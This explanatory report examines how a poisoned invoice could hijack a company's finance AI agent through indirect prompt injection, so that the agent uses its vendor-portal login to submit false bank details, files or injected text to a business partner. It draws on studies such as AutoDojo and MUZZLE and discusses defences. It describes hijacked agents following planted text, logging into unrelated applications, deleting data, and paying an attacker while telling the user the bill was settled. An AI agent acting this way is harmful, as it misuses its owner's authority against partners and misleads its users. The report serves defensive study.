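# Attacks between companies through a hijacked AI agent's vendor portal login

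## What is the attack, and who is involved?

In an attack through a hijacked AI agent's vendor portal login, an outsider uses one company's agent to deliver harmful material to that company's business partner. The attacker plants text in a document the agent will read, such as an invoice. The text redirects the agent to log in to the partner's vendor portal, the website where the partner collects paperwork from its suppliers, and submit what the attacker wants. The attacker does not steal a password or break into the partner's systems. The full chain is largely a constructed scenario. Companies already run the kinds of agent it needs, and researchers have shown that hostile documents can redirect agents, but the step from one company into the next rests mostly on inference.

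For example, a parts maker (the sending company) might supply a food producer (the receiving company) with parts for its machines. The parts maker runs an AI agent in its finance office. Each month the agent reads 400 invoices from the firm's suppliers, and it files the firm's own invoices by logging in to the vendor portals of 30 customers, including the food producer. An attacker sends the parts maker a poisoned invoice. The agent mistakes the attacker's text for part of its job, logs in to the food producer's portal as usual, and submits a payload, which could be false business data, a file with active content, or text aimed at an AI agent at the food producer. The food producer handles 10,000 submissions a month, or about 475 every working day, and processes this one along with the others.

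These figures are all illustrative, but 30 logins is realistic. Billtrust, which sells software for collecting customer payments, quotes an employee whose customers manage "20, 30 or even 50" sets of portal requirements. Kurdin writes in *Monk Now Submits Your Invoices to Every AP Portal* that a supplier with 200 large customers can end up with logins to 30 or 40 systems.

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions as well as produce text. Its owner gives it a goal and connects it to tools, such as a mailbox, a web browser, the accounting system and a store of passwords. The model chooses each action based on everything it has read so far. An older automation script, by contrast, copies the same fields in the same order whatever is on the invoice. Forrester's *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026* defines such agents as "proactive, goal-driven"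 and working "within defined guardrails", and adds that vendors use the label far more often than their products justify.

### What a vendor portal accepts

A vendor portal is a website or interface where a company's registered suppliers log in to file invoices, documents, account changes and messages. It is also called a supplier portal, or an AP portal after accounts payable, the department that pays the bills. Many large buyers refuse invoices by email. Monk automates invoicing and collections, and 92% of its customers' invoices to large firms have to go through a portal or network, according to Kurdin. Buyers commonly use portal software from firms such as Coupa, SAP Ariba, Workday or Oracle, so the parts maker and the food producer often deal with each other through another company's software.

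Suppliers send more than invoices through these portals. Coupa's portal also accepts credit notes, product catalogues, shipment notices and the addresses to which customers should send payment. Workday's *Concept* page on its supplier portal also lists bank accounts, alternative company names, bids for new work and comments addressed to the buyer's staff. Organisations use these functions in practice. The University of Oxford's *iSupplier* portal lets selected suppliers maintain their own bank details and suggest changes to catalogue entries, and UK SBS's *Supplier Portal Log In Guide* tells suppliers that they can manage their banking information there. May's *Suppliers Portal Overview* describes a portal with a separate tab for compliance documents, where a food producer would collect safety and quality certificates. Some portals also take support tickets. Much of this material is free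 text or attached files, which let a sender include far more than an invoice number field does.

How closely a buyer checks a supplier's submission depends on its type. In Workday's design, a new bank account goes to a designated person for review and approval. According to Coupa's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a customer must approve a supplier's changed bank details before it can process later invoices. Catalogue entries can receive less review. Oracle advertises that suppliers can maintain prices and descriptions "with minimal intervention by procurement staff".

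A supplier's computers can also deliver the same material without a web page. Electronic data interchange (EDI) sends orders and invoices between companies as structured messages in an agreed format. A programming interface (API) lets one company's software call functions in another's directly. Coupa accepts invoices through its website, by email, and in cXML, a structured format for purchasing documents. Agent2Agent (A2A), a newer route, is an open protocol that lets one party's AI agent send tasks and messages to another's. These routes usually use a key or certificate instead of a password, but an agent that can use the key can still send material in the supplier's name, just as it could with the password.

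### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The attacker uses indirect prompt injection, which means placing text in material that an AI system will read, worded so that the system acts on it as if its user had asked. In direct prompt injection, the user types the hostile instructions. The indirect form works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the contents of an invoice as one stream of text. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of attacks on Google's protocol for payments by AI agents, cites earlier research in which injected text changed agents' behavior and triggered unintended tool use "without breaking access controls". A hijacked agent is one that pursues the attacker's goal in this way while still holding its owner's logins and permissions.

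Invoices are a common example in the security literature. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for defending agents, describes a finance assistant that reads a legitimate-looking invoice with a hidden injection and swaps the supplier's bank account number for the attacker's. The company that owns the assistant bears that loss, whereas in the parts maker's case the agent harms someone other than its owner. Deb Banerjee, chief technology officer of the security firm Anvilogic, argues more broadly in SupplyChainBrain's *Managing Vendor AI Agent Risk in the Supply Chain* that one compromised agent "puts the entire partner ecosystem at risk". He cites an injection attack that researchers demonstrated against Microsoft's Copilot assistant, but no case in which a hijacked agent went on to harm a partner.

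Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) took the idea from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write files there. That directory also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

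Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources", the customer who ran it and the staff who had licensed it. The compiler could not state which authority it was using for which file. Adding more checks on file names did not help much, because a customer might have a good reason to write to another directory, and each new rule either opened a hole or broke some legitimate program. His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. Under that scheme, a customer who named the billing file would also have had to supply permission to use it, which the customer did not have.

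The parts maker's agent fits this pattern, but the attacker starts with less access than Tymshare's customer, who had an account and a right to run the compiler. The attacker has only an invoice in the parts maker's inbox. The attacker can still get more, because text in an invoice can give an agent an entirely new task, while the compiler followed fixed code and misapplied its authority to one file name. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay from the security firm Semgrep, predicts that networks of AI agents will multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities as the cure.

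Three checks at the food producer's end are easily confused: authentication, authorisation and content validation. Authentication checks who is submitting, and the hijacked agent passes because it uses the parts maker's real credentials. Authorisation checks what that party may do, and the agent passes again if the supplier is allowed to file that kind of payload. For example, a login that can send invoices but not change bank details would block a change of bank details but let an invoice through. Content validation checks whether the submitted material is safe and true. A forged invoice can pass the first two checks even when they work perfectly, because neither examines its contents.

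OWASP (2025), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The attack fits several of its categories. The takeover is Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), the harmful use of ordinary portal functions is Tool Misuse (ASI02), and the use of the parts maker's login falls under Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03). TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes ASI03 as agents reusing, escalating or leaking inherited access. The effects at the food producer could count as Cascading Failures (ASI08), which *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) describes as false signals spreading through automated pipelines.

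### How far companies already use such agents

The scenario requires an agent that reads invoices from outside the company and an agent that operates portals. Companies use both, but it is hard to tell how widely, and most of the figures come from firms with a commercial interest in the technology.

Surveys from the summer of 2026 give very different figures for how many organisations use AI in accounts payable. IFOL (2026), a professional body for finance operations that worked with the software firm SAP Concur, found that 19% already use it and another 30% plan to within a year. Basware's *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (2026), which reports a study the invoicing company commissioned, puts the figure at 67%. Ardent Partners' *The State of AP 2026 Pt. 1* (2026), a survey of 194 finance leaders sponsored by two software vendors, reports nearly six in ten, but includes pilots. Different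 definitions probably explain much of the gap, since IFOL's figure also rises to 67% when it includes organisations that are piloting AI or actively exploring it. In IFOL's survey, 77% of organisations still key in invoices by hand, which suggests that the lower figures are closer to everyday practice.

In these surveys, "AI" also includes software that only extracts data. Among the AI users IFOL surveyed, 58% use it to capture invoice data and 49% use it for matching and approvals. A tool that only copies invoice totals into a ledger can make mistakes, but it has no portal login to misuse.

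Still, agents that do more are in production. Forrester reports that agents take in invoices from emails, supplier portals and EDI feeds, and that invoice capture already runs unattended at many organisations. SAP's *Autonomous Spend* page advertises an assistant that reads emailed invoices, PDFs and images, resolves discrepancies, and completes some actions itself. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* cited Coupa's figures for an agent that assembled 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks, though a person or a separate system still had to release the money. By then, more than 450 Coupa customers had some AI agent in production.

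That caution about the last step is common. In a survey of large US companies, PYMNTS found that 89% use agentic AI, but 78% would limit agents to reading company directories and only 20% would let them complete tasks, with or without approval. If companies configure their agents the way they answered, the parts maker is in a minority.

Companies nevertheless sell portal filing as a product. CFO Dive covered the launch of an agent from Tesorio, a finance software company, that goes into customers' portals for a supplier, submits invoices and follows them through approval. Tesorio claims on its *Supplier Portal AI* page that its agents log in to Coupa and Ariba, fill in the forms and attach documents "without human intervention". Monk's service is the closest match to the running example. According to Kurdin, it works with more than 600 portals, mostly through the browser as a person would,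 and uploads 87% of invoices autonomously, with human reviewers for the rest. It also completes the registration forms, including bank and tax details.

Two features of Monk's service matter to the attack. Monk takes every action in the supplier's name and from the supplier's email domain, so the buyer appears to be dealing with one consistent party. Monk also routes two-factor login codes to a place where its system can read them. A second factor normally stops an outsider who has only the password, but it would not stop a hijacked agent that routinely receives the codes.

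It is unclear how many suppliers have given such services their portal logins. Some agents also work in the other direction, logging in to sellers' systems for the buyer. Melio, a payments platform, runs agents that enter suppliers' billing systems and pay there. The Paypers' *Payhawk launches AI agents for automated invoice retrieval* describes a preview feature in which an employee authenticates an agent in a browser session and the agent then collects invoices from sellers' websites.

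The parts maker's agent both reads incoming invoices and submits outgoing ones, two jobs that these products mostly keep separate. Monk and Tesorio send invoices out, while the SAP and Coupa agents work on the paying side. If a firm bought separate agents for the two jobs, one would read strangers' invoices and the other would hold the portal logins. The attacker's text would then need a path between them, perhaps a shared mailbox or a supplier record that both agents read. The example assumes a general finance agent with access to everything, which makes the attack easier. An agent that only submits invoices would still read some outside material, such as purchase orders and rejection notices, so splitting the jobs would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

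## How can an invoice take control of an AI agent?

The invoice an accountant sees on screen can differ from the text a language model receives. When a supplier emails the parts maker a PDF, software opens the attachment, extracts its text and adds that text to the model's input. The model then chooses the agent's next action. The attacker needs no flaw in the mail program or the PDF reader, because the attack works through the text the model reads. Researchers have demonstrated this step many times, though every success rate given here comes from a test rather than an attack on a working company.

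### From the attachment to the model's input

A PDF stores characters together with instructions for drawing them, such as font, size, colour and position. A viewer follows those instructions to display the page, but text-extraction software collects the characters and usually discards most of the instructions. White letters on a white background, letters too small to read and letters beyond the edge of the page can all come out as ordinary text. An email's formatting code can also contain text that the mail program never displays. Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards) for Claude Opus 5 gives the example of an email with hidden text instructing the agent that summarises it to send out recent internal communications.

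Scanned invoices go through optical character recognition, which reads only what is visible on the page. Some systems give the model a picture of the page, which also leaves out hidden text. Neither method protects against a false statement printed where anyone can see it.

The extracted text then joins the single stream the model reads, which also contains the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool (including portal logins), the current request and the results of earlier steps. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that special markers in this stream show where the owner's instructions, the user's request and a tool's output begin. The model's architecture does not separate them any further, so a line from the invoice goes through the same computation as a line from the finance director.

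### Why the markers do not hold

Programmers largely solved a similar problem in older software by sending a database its query and a customer's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. Developers train it to rank the owner's instructions above a document's contents, but training only makes the right behaviour likely, and an attacker can search for the exceptions.

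Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how the markers register inside a model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different markers and trained small classifiers to tell, from the model's internal activity, which marker surrounded a passage. Since the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct markers. The figure was still 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as user text, which shows that the writing style had more influence than the markers.

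This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues planted forged reasoning that models mistook for their own. When they rewrote it in a neutral style but kept the argument, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. All six models in that experiment were from OpenAI and none was newer than GPT-5, so later training may have weakened the effect.

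The weakness was known before companies gave agents logins. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits Greshake and colleagues (2023) with introducing indirect prompt injection, after earlier work on users who typed hostile instructions themselves.

### Hidden commands and false bills

A poisoned invoice can take two forms. In one, the document contains a command. For example, the standard attack in AgentDojo, a test environment where agents work with simulated bank accounts, messages and bookings, is a fake message from the user with an instruction to carry out another task first. An attacker can hide such a command from a person looking at the page, but any person or filter that reads the extracted text can easily spot it.

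The other form is a bill with something to settle. It contains no command, and every line could appear on a genuine invoice. The parts maker has already told its agent to deal with bills, so the attacker only has to supply false details for the agent to act on.

Models that ignore injected commands can still be deceived by a false bill. Hofer and colleagues had one language model write injections and improve them by trial and error against another. Blunt claims of authority often worked on the first attempt against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but largely failed against GPT-5. The injections that succeeded against GPT-5 looked like expected document content. In one case, the model treated false payment instructions as part of a real bill. It flagged that the account number looked nonstandard and requested confirmation, but still included the attacker's details in its plan.

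Better tracking of where text comes from would not fully solve this. A model could correctly identify that an account number came from a supplier's PDF and still use it, since that is where account numbers normally come from. Role confusion therefore explains the hidden command well but the false bill much less well.

A false bill alone is the lesser danger to the food producer, because it would most likely lead the parts maker to make a false payment. To reach the food producer's portal, the text has to make a submission there look like part of the agent's job. Hofer and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which the injection presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. GPT-5 accepted deleting a file as a condition for creating a calendar event. Filing a document with a customer could be presented as a similar required step, but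 the study did not include a vendor portal, so this is an inference.

### What AutoDojo tested

Most developers test their defences against a fixed list of hostile texts. A filter can score well by recognising the list's typical phrases, but a real attacker would change them. AutoDojo adds an attacker that changes the phrases automatically.

The process starts with known injections, each scored by how often it succeeds. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main tests, receives the five best with their scores, reasons about why some worked and others failed, and writes a new version. The software inserts that version into the document, runs the agent and records the score. After six rounds it keeps the best new text. The attacker does not know which defence is running or what the user asked for, and sees only the successes. Ma and colleagues consider this realistic because a thief can count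 the payments that arrive. Attacking the food producer's portal this way would be harder, because submissions there go to the food producer and might leave the attacker nothing to count.

One test shows the difference between the two kinds of invoice. The user asked an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, to pay a December bill. PIGuard, a classifier trained to detect injections, checked each sentence and removed suspicious ones. When the bill contained the standard command, PIGuard removed nearly all of it and the attack failed. AutoDojo's version included a tiny verification fee, a payee account and a notice that the payment details had changed. PIGuard passed it on unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker and told the user the bill was settled.

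The table shows the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reached the attacker's goal, across 389 combinations of user task and attack. The first figure in each cell is for the fixed attack and the second is for AutoDojo.

| Target model | No defence | PIGuard | DataFilter | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% / 52.4% | 0.0% / 28.0% | 12.6% / 33.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% / 34.7% | 0.0% / 4.6% | 14.4% / 26.5% | 0.3% / 0.3% |
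| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% / 16.5% | 0.0% / 10.5% | 2.3% / 14.7% | 0.8% / 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% / 8.7% | 0.0% / 5.1% | 0.8% / 4.6% | 1.8% / 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% / 1.8% | 0.0% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 1.5% | 0.3% / 0.5% |

AutoDojo sometimes scores below the fixed attack because its rules don't allow it to reuse an existing text, even when that text works better. A real attacker could use whichever text was stronger.

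The choice of model mattered more than the choice of filter. Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence did better than GPT-4o-mini with either filter. The banking tasks are the most relevant to an invoice agent, and AutoDojo succeeded in 56.3% of those cases against GPT-4o-mini with the PIGuard filter. Against DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a stronger model, with the same filter, it succeeded in 13.2% of banking cases and 8.2% overall. The study gives single estimates without margins of error, so small differences between results mean little.

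CaMeL, which held up best, splits the work between two models, unlike the two filters. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone, before any outside text arrives. The other reads the untrusted document but cannot use tools. Software then checks where each value in a proposed action came from. On the banking tasks, neither attack succeeded against CaMeL with any of the five models. But even with no attack present, GPT-4o-mini completed only 26.3% of its ordinary tasks under CaMeL, compared with 66.7% without a defence. PIGuard lowered the rate to 43.9% because it deleted harmless text that the agent needed.

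The wording of the owner's request also made a large difference. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they left to outside text. Against GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the request left nothing open, such as changing an address to one the user supplies. It succeeded in 31.1% of cases where a document supplied the details, such as the amount and payee for a particular bill, and in 54.2% where outside text also determined the action, such as doing everything on a to-do list. The last figure rests on only 24 cases, and one group of tasks in a second benchmark did not show this ordering. If the pattern holds, telling the agent to process whatever arrives in the finance inbox is about the riskiest instruction the parts maker could give.

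### How well current models resist

AutoDojo's main targets were mostly small, cheap models. Developers of the most capable models publish their own figures, many of them based on tests by the security firm Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported on a public competition in which people attacked agents through emails, documents and code. The team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. Gray Swan later turned attacks from such contests into a benchmark, a fixed set that developers can run against each new model.

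Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 against 1,130 of these attacks across 28 scenarios, choosing attacks that had worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Other companies' models did much worse on the same set. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

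OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% for Astra within 15 attempts, on a different set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks. This figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 2.0% because the two tests are not equally hard. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% on OpenAI's set and 20.0% on Anthropic's.

The attacks in both sets were fixed in advance and not adjusted to the model under test. Anthropic also ran a coding test with an automated attacker that had practised on earlier models in the same 40 scenarios. The attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 13 scenarios. With Anthropic's detection software switched on, 0.18% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 4 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, since a real attacker rarely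 knows the target so well or gets so many tries. But the attacker had not practised on Opus 5 itself, and might have done better if it had.

In the study by Hofer and colleagues, the attacker adapted directly to its target. Their best attacks on GPT-5, a frontier model in 2025, succeeded in 4.5% to 4.7% of runs. The study paired users' tasks with attackers' goals in 80 combinations, and one method succeeded on 30% of them at least once in four attempts. That method never succeeded on travel bookings, a field outside its practice tasks. The researchers also used a second, more mathematical method to tune attack texts on small open models, but those texts worked on GPT-5 less than 1% of the time. These results suggest that an attacker needs access to something close to the parts maker's own model, and some practice on finance work. Many attacks also failed because GPT-5 asked the user for more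 details. This protects the parts maker only if someone is there to answer and notices that the question is odd.

A developer's own automated tests can rank models differently. OpenAI found that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks from OpenAI's in-house attacking system, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trains its models against that kind of attacker, so other attackers' methods might succeed more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives failure rates on these tests of 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% for Luna, also in the GPT-5.6 family, and cautions that they do not represent the probability of a real breach. Luna did better than Sol on these tests but was more than twice as easy to break on the Gray Swan set, so a company choosing a model for its finance agent could reach opposite conclusions.

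How often attacks succeed also depends on the interface the agent uses. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Portal agents mostly work through a browser, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. The same article notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

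### What repeated attempts add

Even a low success rate matters if the attacker can try often. Suppose each poisoned invoice has a 0.5% chance of hijacking an agent, which was the single-attempt rate for Opus 4.8 on the Gray Swan set. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 invoices succeeds is 1 - 0.995^200, or about 63%. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, the chance is about 33%.

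Repeated attempts against one target are rarely independent. In Anthropic's coding test, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, 200 per scenario would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but the attacker broke 13. Older models show the same shortfall. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Independent attempts would have succeeded about 38% of the time for ten and 99% for a hundred.

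The shortfall arises because targets differ in ways an average doesn't show. If one company in 20 runs an agent that falls for 10% of poisoned invoices, and the other 19 run agents that never do, the average is still 0.5%. But an attacker who picks one company at random and sends it 200 invoices now has about a 5% chance of success, because 19 times out of 20 that company's agent never falls for them.

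An attacker who can see the results may improve with practice, although the gain was modest in AutoDojo's tests against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, where the success rate rose from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve. Repeated attempts are also more likely to be discovered. In the running example, 200 poisoned invoices would be half of what the parts maker reads in a month, and someone in the finance office would probably notice.

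An attacker who does not care which company's agent is hijacked can avoid both problems by sending one invoice to each of 200 companies. If the attacker picks the companies at random and their agents differ, the chance of at least one success is again 63%, and no finance office sees more than one strange invoice. Many companies buy the same agent from the same software firm, though, and a text that fails against one copy will usually fail against the others. That lowers the chance of at least one success, but a text that works could hijack many of those companies' agents at once.

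## What can the hijacked agent do with its supplier login?

A hijacked agent can do whatever its login allows, because the partner's portal checks the login but cannot check why it is being used. The parts maker's agent could file invoices with the food producer, attach files, write messages and perhaps propose a new bank account. Researchers have shown a hijacked agent logging in to a second application unrelated to its task. They did not use a vendor portal, so the possible actions described here are inferred from how agents and portals work.

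### How the agent holds its access

The simplest way to give an agent access to a vendor portal is through a saved browser session. After someone logs in, the website gives the browser a small piece of data and accepts it in place of the password until it expires, so an agent working in that browser is already logged in. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes an agent that clicks links and fills out forms "using your existing logins", and lists vendor portals among the tools it can reach. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* gives an example in which a user asks the agent to collect amounts and dates from invoices in several vendor portals. An agent doing that job reads other companies' documents while it is logged in to several portals at once.

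A company can also store a password for the agent. With Microsoft's computer-use agents, the owner enters the credentials in advance and the software supplies them when a sign-in page appears. The password stays in Microsoft's internal storage or in a separate secrets store that the owner controls.

A portal may issue an access token for direct connections between programs. The token is a string of characters that the agent's software presents with each request. Access tokens expire, so the software also keeps a longer-lived token that it can exchange for a new access token. Monk's *Playbook for Ariba, Coupa, and SAP Business Network* recommends keeping tokens and API keys in a vault and replacing them automatically. Other connections use a certificate, and the sender's computer proves that it holds the matching private key without revealing it.

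These precautions mostly protect against theft. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of login standards for agents, describes vaults that keep the real credential and give the agent only a reference to it, so a thief who copies the reference gets nothing usable. But a hijacked agent can still log in to the food producer's portal through the vault, as it does every month, without copying anything. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes keeping agents' keys in secure hardware, but concedes that injected text could still make an agent misuse any service it has permission to use.

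Existing login standards also lead companies to give agents more access than they need. OAuth, the standard behind many access tokens, was designed for a person who is present to give consent and one program that then calls one service, but an agent often acts long after its user has left. According to *AI Identity*, companies that apply OAuth to agents unchanged end up letting the agent reuse a person's token or giving it a broad, lasting key. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools. It found that 53% rely on fixed keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% use OAuth, though finance software may do better.

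### Why the sending company's logs look normal

A hijacked agent doesn't log in from a strange place or try to open something forbidden, which are the signs security staff usually look for. Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, research from the security company Trend Micro, describes an agent that uses its approved tools to post secret tokens in a public comment thread from its own account. No alert fires, and the log records routine operations. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five other government agencies, includes a similar invented example. In it, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then modifies contracts and approves payments through the agent, leaving audit logs that "appear legitimate".

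Kunsavalikar's *From Text File to Data Breach* demonstrates an attack on an agent that monitored a storage folder where vendors uploaded invoices. The agent also held more powerful credentials for emergencies. Hidden text in one invoice led it to treat the situation as an emergency, read executives' pay from a restricted system, and write the data to the vendors' folder, where the attacker could collect it. This took less than 14 seconds. The agent refused on some runs, but Kunsavalikar gives no success rate, and the firm that published the demonstration sells monitoring software.

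The agent had permission for every step in that attack, and only the sequence was odd. The parts maker's log might not show even an odd sequence, because its agent ordinarily reads an invoice and then logs in to the food producer's portal. A more useful warning would be a submission that has no matching sale in the parts maker's own accounts.

### What happened in the MUZZLE tests

*MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hostile text in one web application could send an agent into another. The tests ran in a sealed environment with working copies of a code-hosting site, a forum, a classified-ads site and a tool for managing a business database. The main agent tested was BrowserUse, an open-source browser agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

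MUZZLE, the automated attacker, first records which parts of each page the agent reads during an ordinary task. It then gives the agent the attacker's goal as a separate task and records the steps needed to complete it. Using both records, it writes a hostile text, plants it somewhere an ordinary user could post, such as a reply to an advertisement, and runs the original task again. A language model judges whether the attack worked. If it failed, MUZZLE revises the text or moves it elsewhere.

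In one test, the user asked the agent to browse advertisements and inquire about an item, but the planted text directed it to the database tool to delete the table of orders. In another, the user asked it to manage issues on the code-hosting site, and the attacker wanted it to delete the user's forum account. The researchers kept the applications' sessions separate, so the agent had to log in to the targeted application. It did so with valid stored credentials, even though the user's task didn't involve that application.

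Syros and colleagues ran each test five times. They counted a partial success when the agent adopted the attacker's goal and a full success when it also completed the goal. The database attack had at least partial success in all five runs and full success in two. The forum attack had at least partial success in four runs and full success in one. Five runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Even if the runs were independent, two successes in five would be compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 85%.

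Each run could also include several revisions of the text. In the database test, one full success came after the second revision and the other after the fifth. This shows that MUZZLE could find a text that worked, but it doesn't mean that a single message would work two times in five. A text that worked once did tend to work again. In reruns of successful attacks within single applications, 26 of 30 attempts succeeded.

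The agents had no dedicated defences. The models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B) are well behind current ones, which resist injections much better in their developers' tests. Both accounts in each test belonged to the same user, so nothing crossed from one company to another. However, GPT-4o often abandoned an attack when the instructions contained destructive words such as "delete" or "drop". Filing a document with a customer is part of a finance agent's normal work, so an instruction to do that would be less likely to make the model stop.

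### What the agent could submit

What the hijacked agent sends determines what else must go wrong at the food producer. False business data can work without a software flaw there, as long as a person or program acts on it. A supplier login normally lets the agent submit invoices and often lets it propose a change of bank details, although many buyers hold such changes for approval.

A thief would gain more by changing the bank details than by submitting a false invoice. The food producer would normally pay a false invoice into the account it has on file, which belongs to the parts maker, so the attacker would get nothing. Changing that account diverts payments for genuine invoices to the attacker and avoids the checks on new invoices, which can be strict. Kurdin lists portals that reject invoices because a purchase order is off by a few cents, an invoice number is already in use or the order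 has closed. An attacker who wants to cause harm without collecting money has more choices, such as submitting a false delivery notice or a forged safety certificate.

A file with active content, such as a spreadsheet with macros or a PDF with a script, contains instructions for a computer to run. Supplier logins usually permit attachments, though a portal may restrict the file types. The attacker must first get the file to the parts maker's agent, perhaps as a second attachment to the email with the poisoned invoice, and the agent must upload it unaltered. The file must then pass any malware scan at the food producer, and someone there must open it in a program that runs the content. MUZZLE did not test attacks whose goal was to upload a file, so it offers little support for this version of the attack.

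The login nearly always lets the hijacked agent enter text aimed at a receiving agent, because that text can go in any field where a supplier writes freely, including item descriptions and comments. The text has an effect only if the food producer runs an AI agent that reads the field and can do something harmful in response. The attacker also has to write text that the parts maker's agent will pass on and that the food producer's agent will act on, even though the first agent may shorten or rephrase it.

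### What the attacker does not know

An outsider may not know that the parts maker supplies the food producer, and usually cannot see the producer's portal. Portals also require different information. According to Monk, Ariba requires a buyer reference, Coupa a shipping reference, and SAP Business Network the taxes on each line. Detailed instructions written for the wrong form would probably fail. MUZZLE had none of these problems, because it could test attacks in the target application and read the messages between the agent and its model.

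Even with those advantages, MUZZLE mostly failed when an attack required a complicated form. One of its goals was to make the code-hosting site send notifications to an outsider, which meant completing a large form over several steps. The agent BrowserUse started on this task in four of five runs but never finished it. Another agent, Agent-E, finished it in one of five runs.

The attacker may not need to know how to fill in the food producer's forms, because the parts maker's agent can already do it. The hostile text might only need to change one detail. *ClawSafety* (2026), a study of attacks on agents through emails and other material, found that injected requests succeeded when they altered something the agent was already writing. The agent refused a request to take a new action, forwarding a file of secrets to a personal address. If finance agents behave the same way, an attacker would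 find it easier to change an invoice that is about to go out than to order a new submission.

The same study also found a natural defence. When an email contained a changed value, the agent compared it with five other sources on its own system, found that none matched, and flagged the change as likely fraud. It accepted a false value only when all five sources matched it. The parts maker's own bank account number appears throughout its records, so an agent that makes this comparison has a good chance of catching a false one.

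### What the sending company could do

Limiting what a hijacked agent can reach is a sounder approach for the parts maker than filtering hostile text before the agent reads it. Syros and colleagues found that detectors did poorly against MUZZLE's attacks. One caught 32% of the pages with an injection and wrongly flagged 5.5% of clean ones. Another caught about 90% but flagged 98% of clean pages, which would stop the agent from working.

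The most useful limit is to have one agent read invoices and give the portal logins to another. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separating agents by function, with roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", and controlling what passes between them. Very little needs to pass between the parts maker's agents, because the company bases its customer invoices on its own sales records, and a supplier's bill should never change those invoices.

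Splitting an agent into two parts does not help if one part can still both read hostile text and act on it. Agent-E has a planner and a separate component that operates the browser. The planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it cannot detect when hostile text has diverted the browser component. In MUZZLE, an attack that adds an unauthorised collaborator to a code project fully succeeded in four of five runs against Agent-E and two of five against BrowserUse, which uses a single model to plan and to operate the browser.

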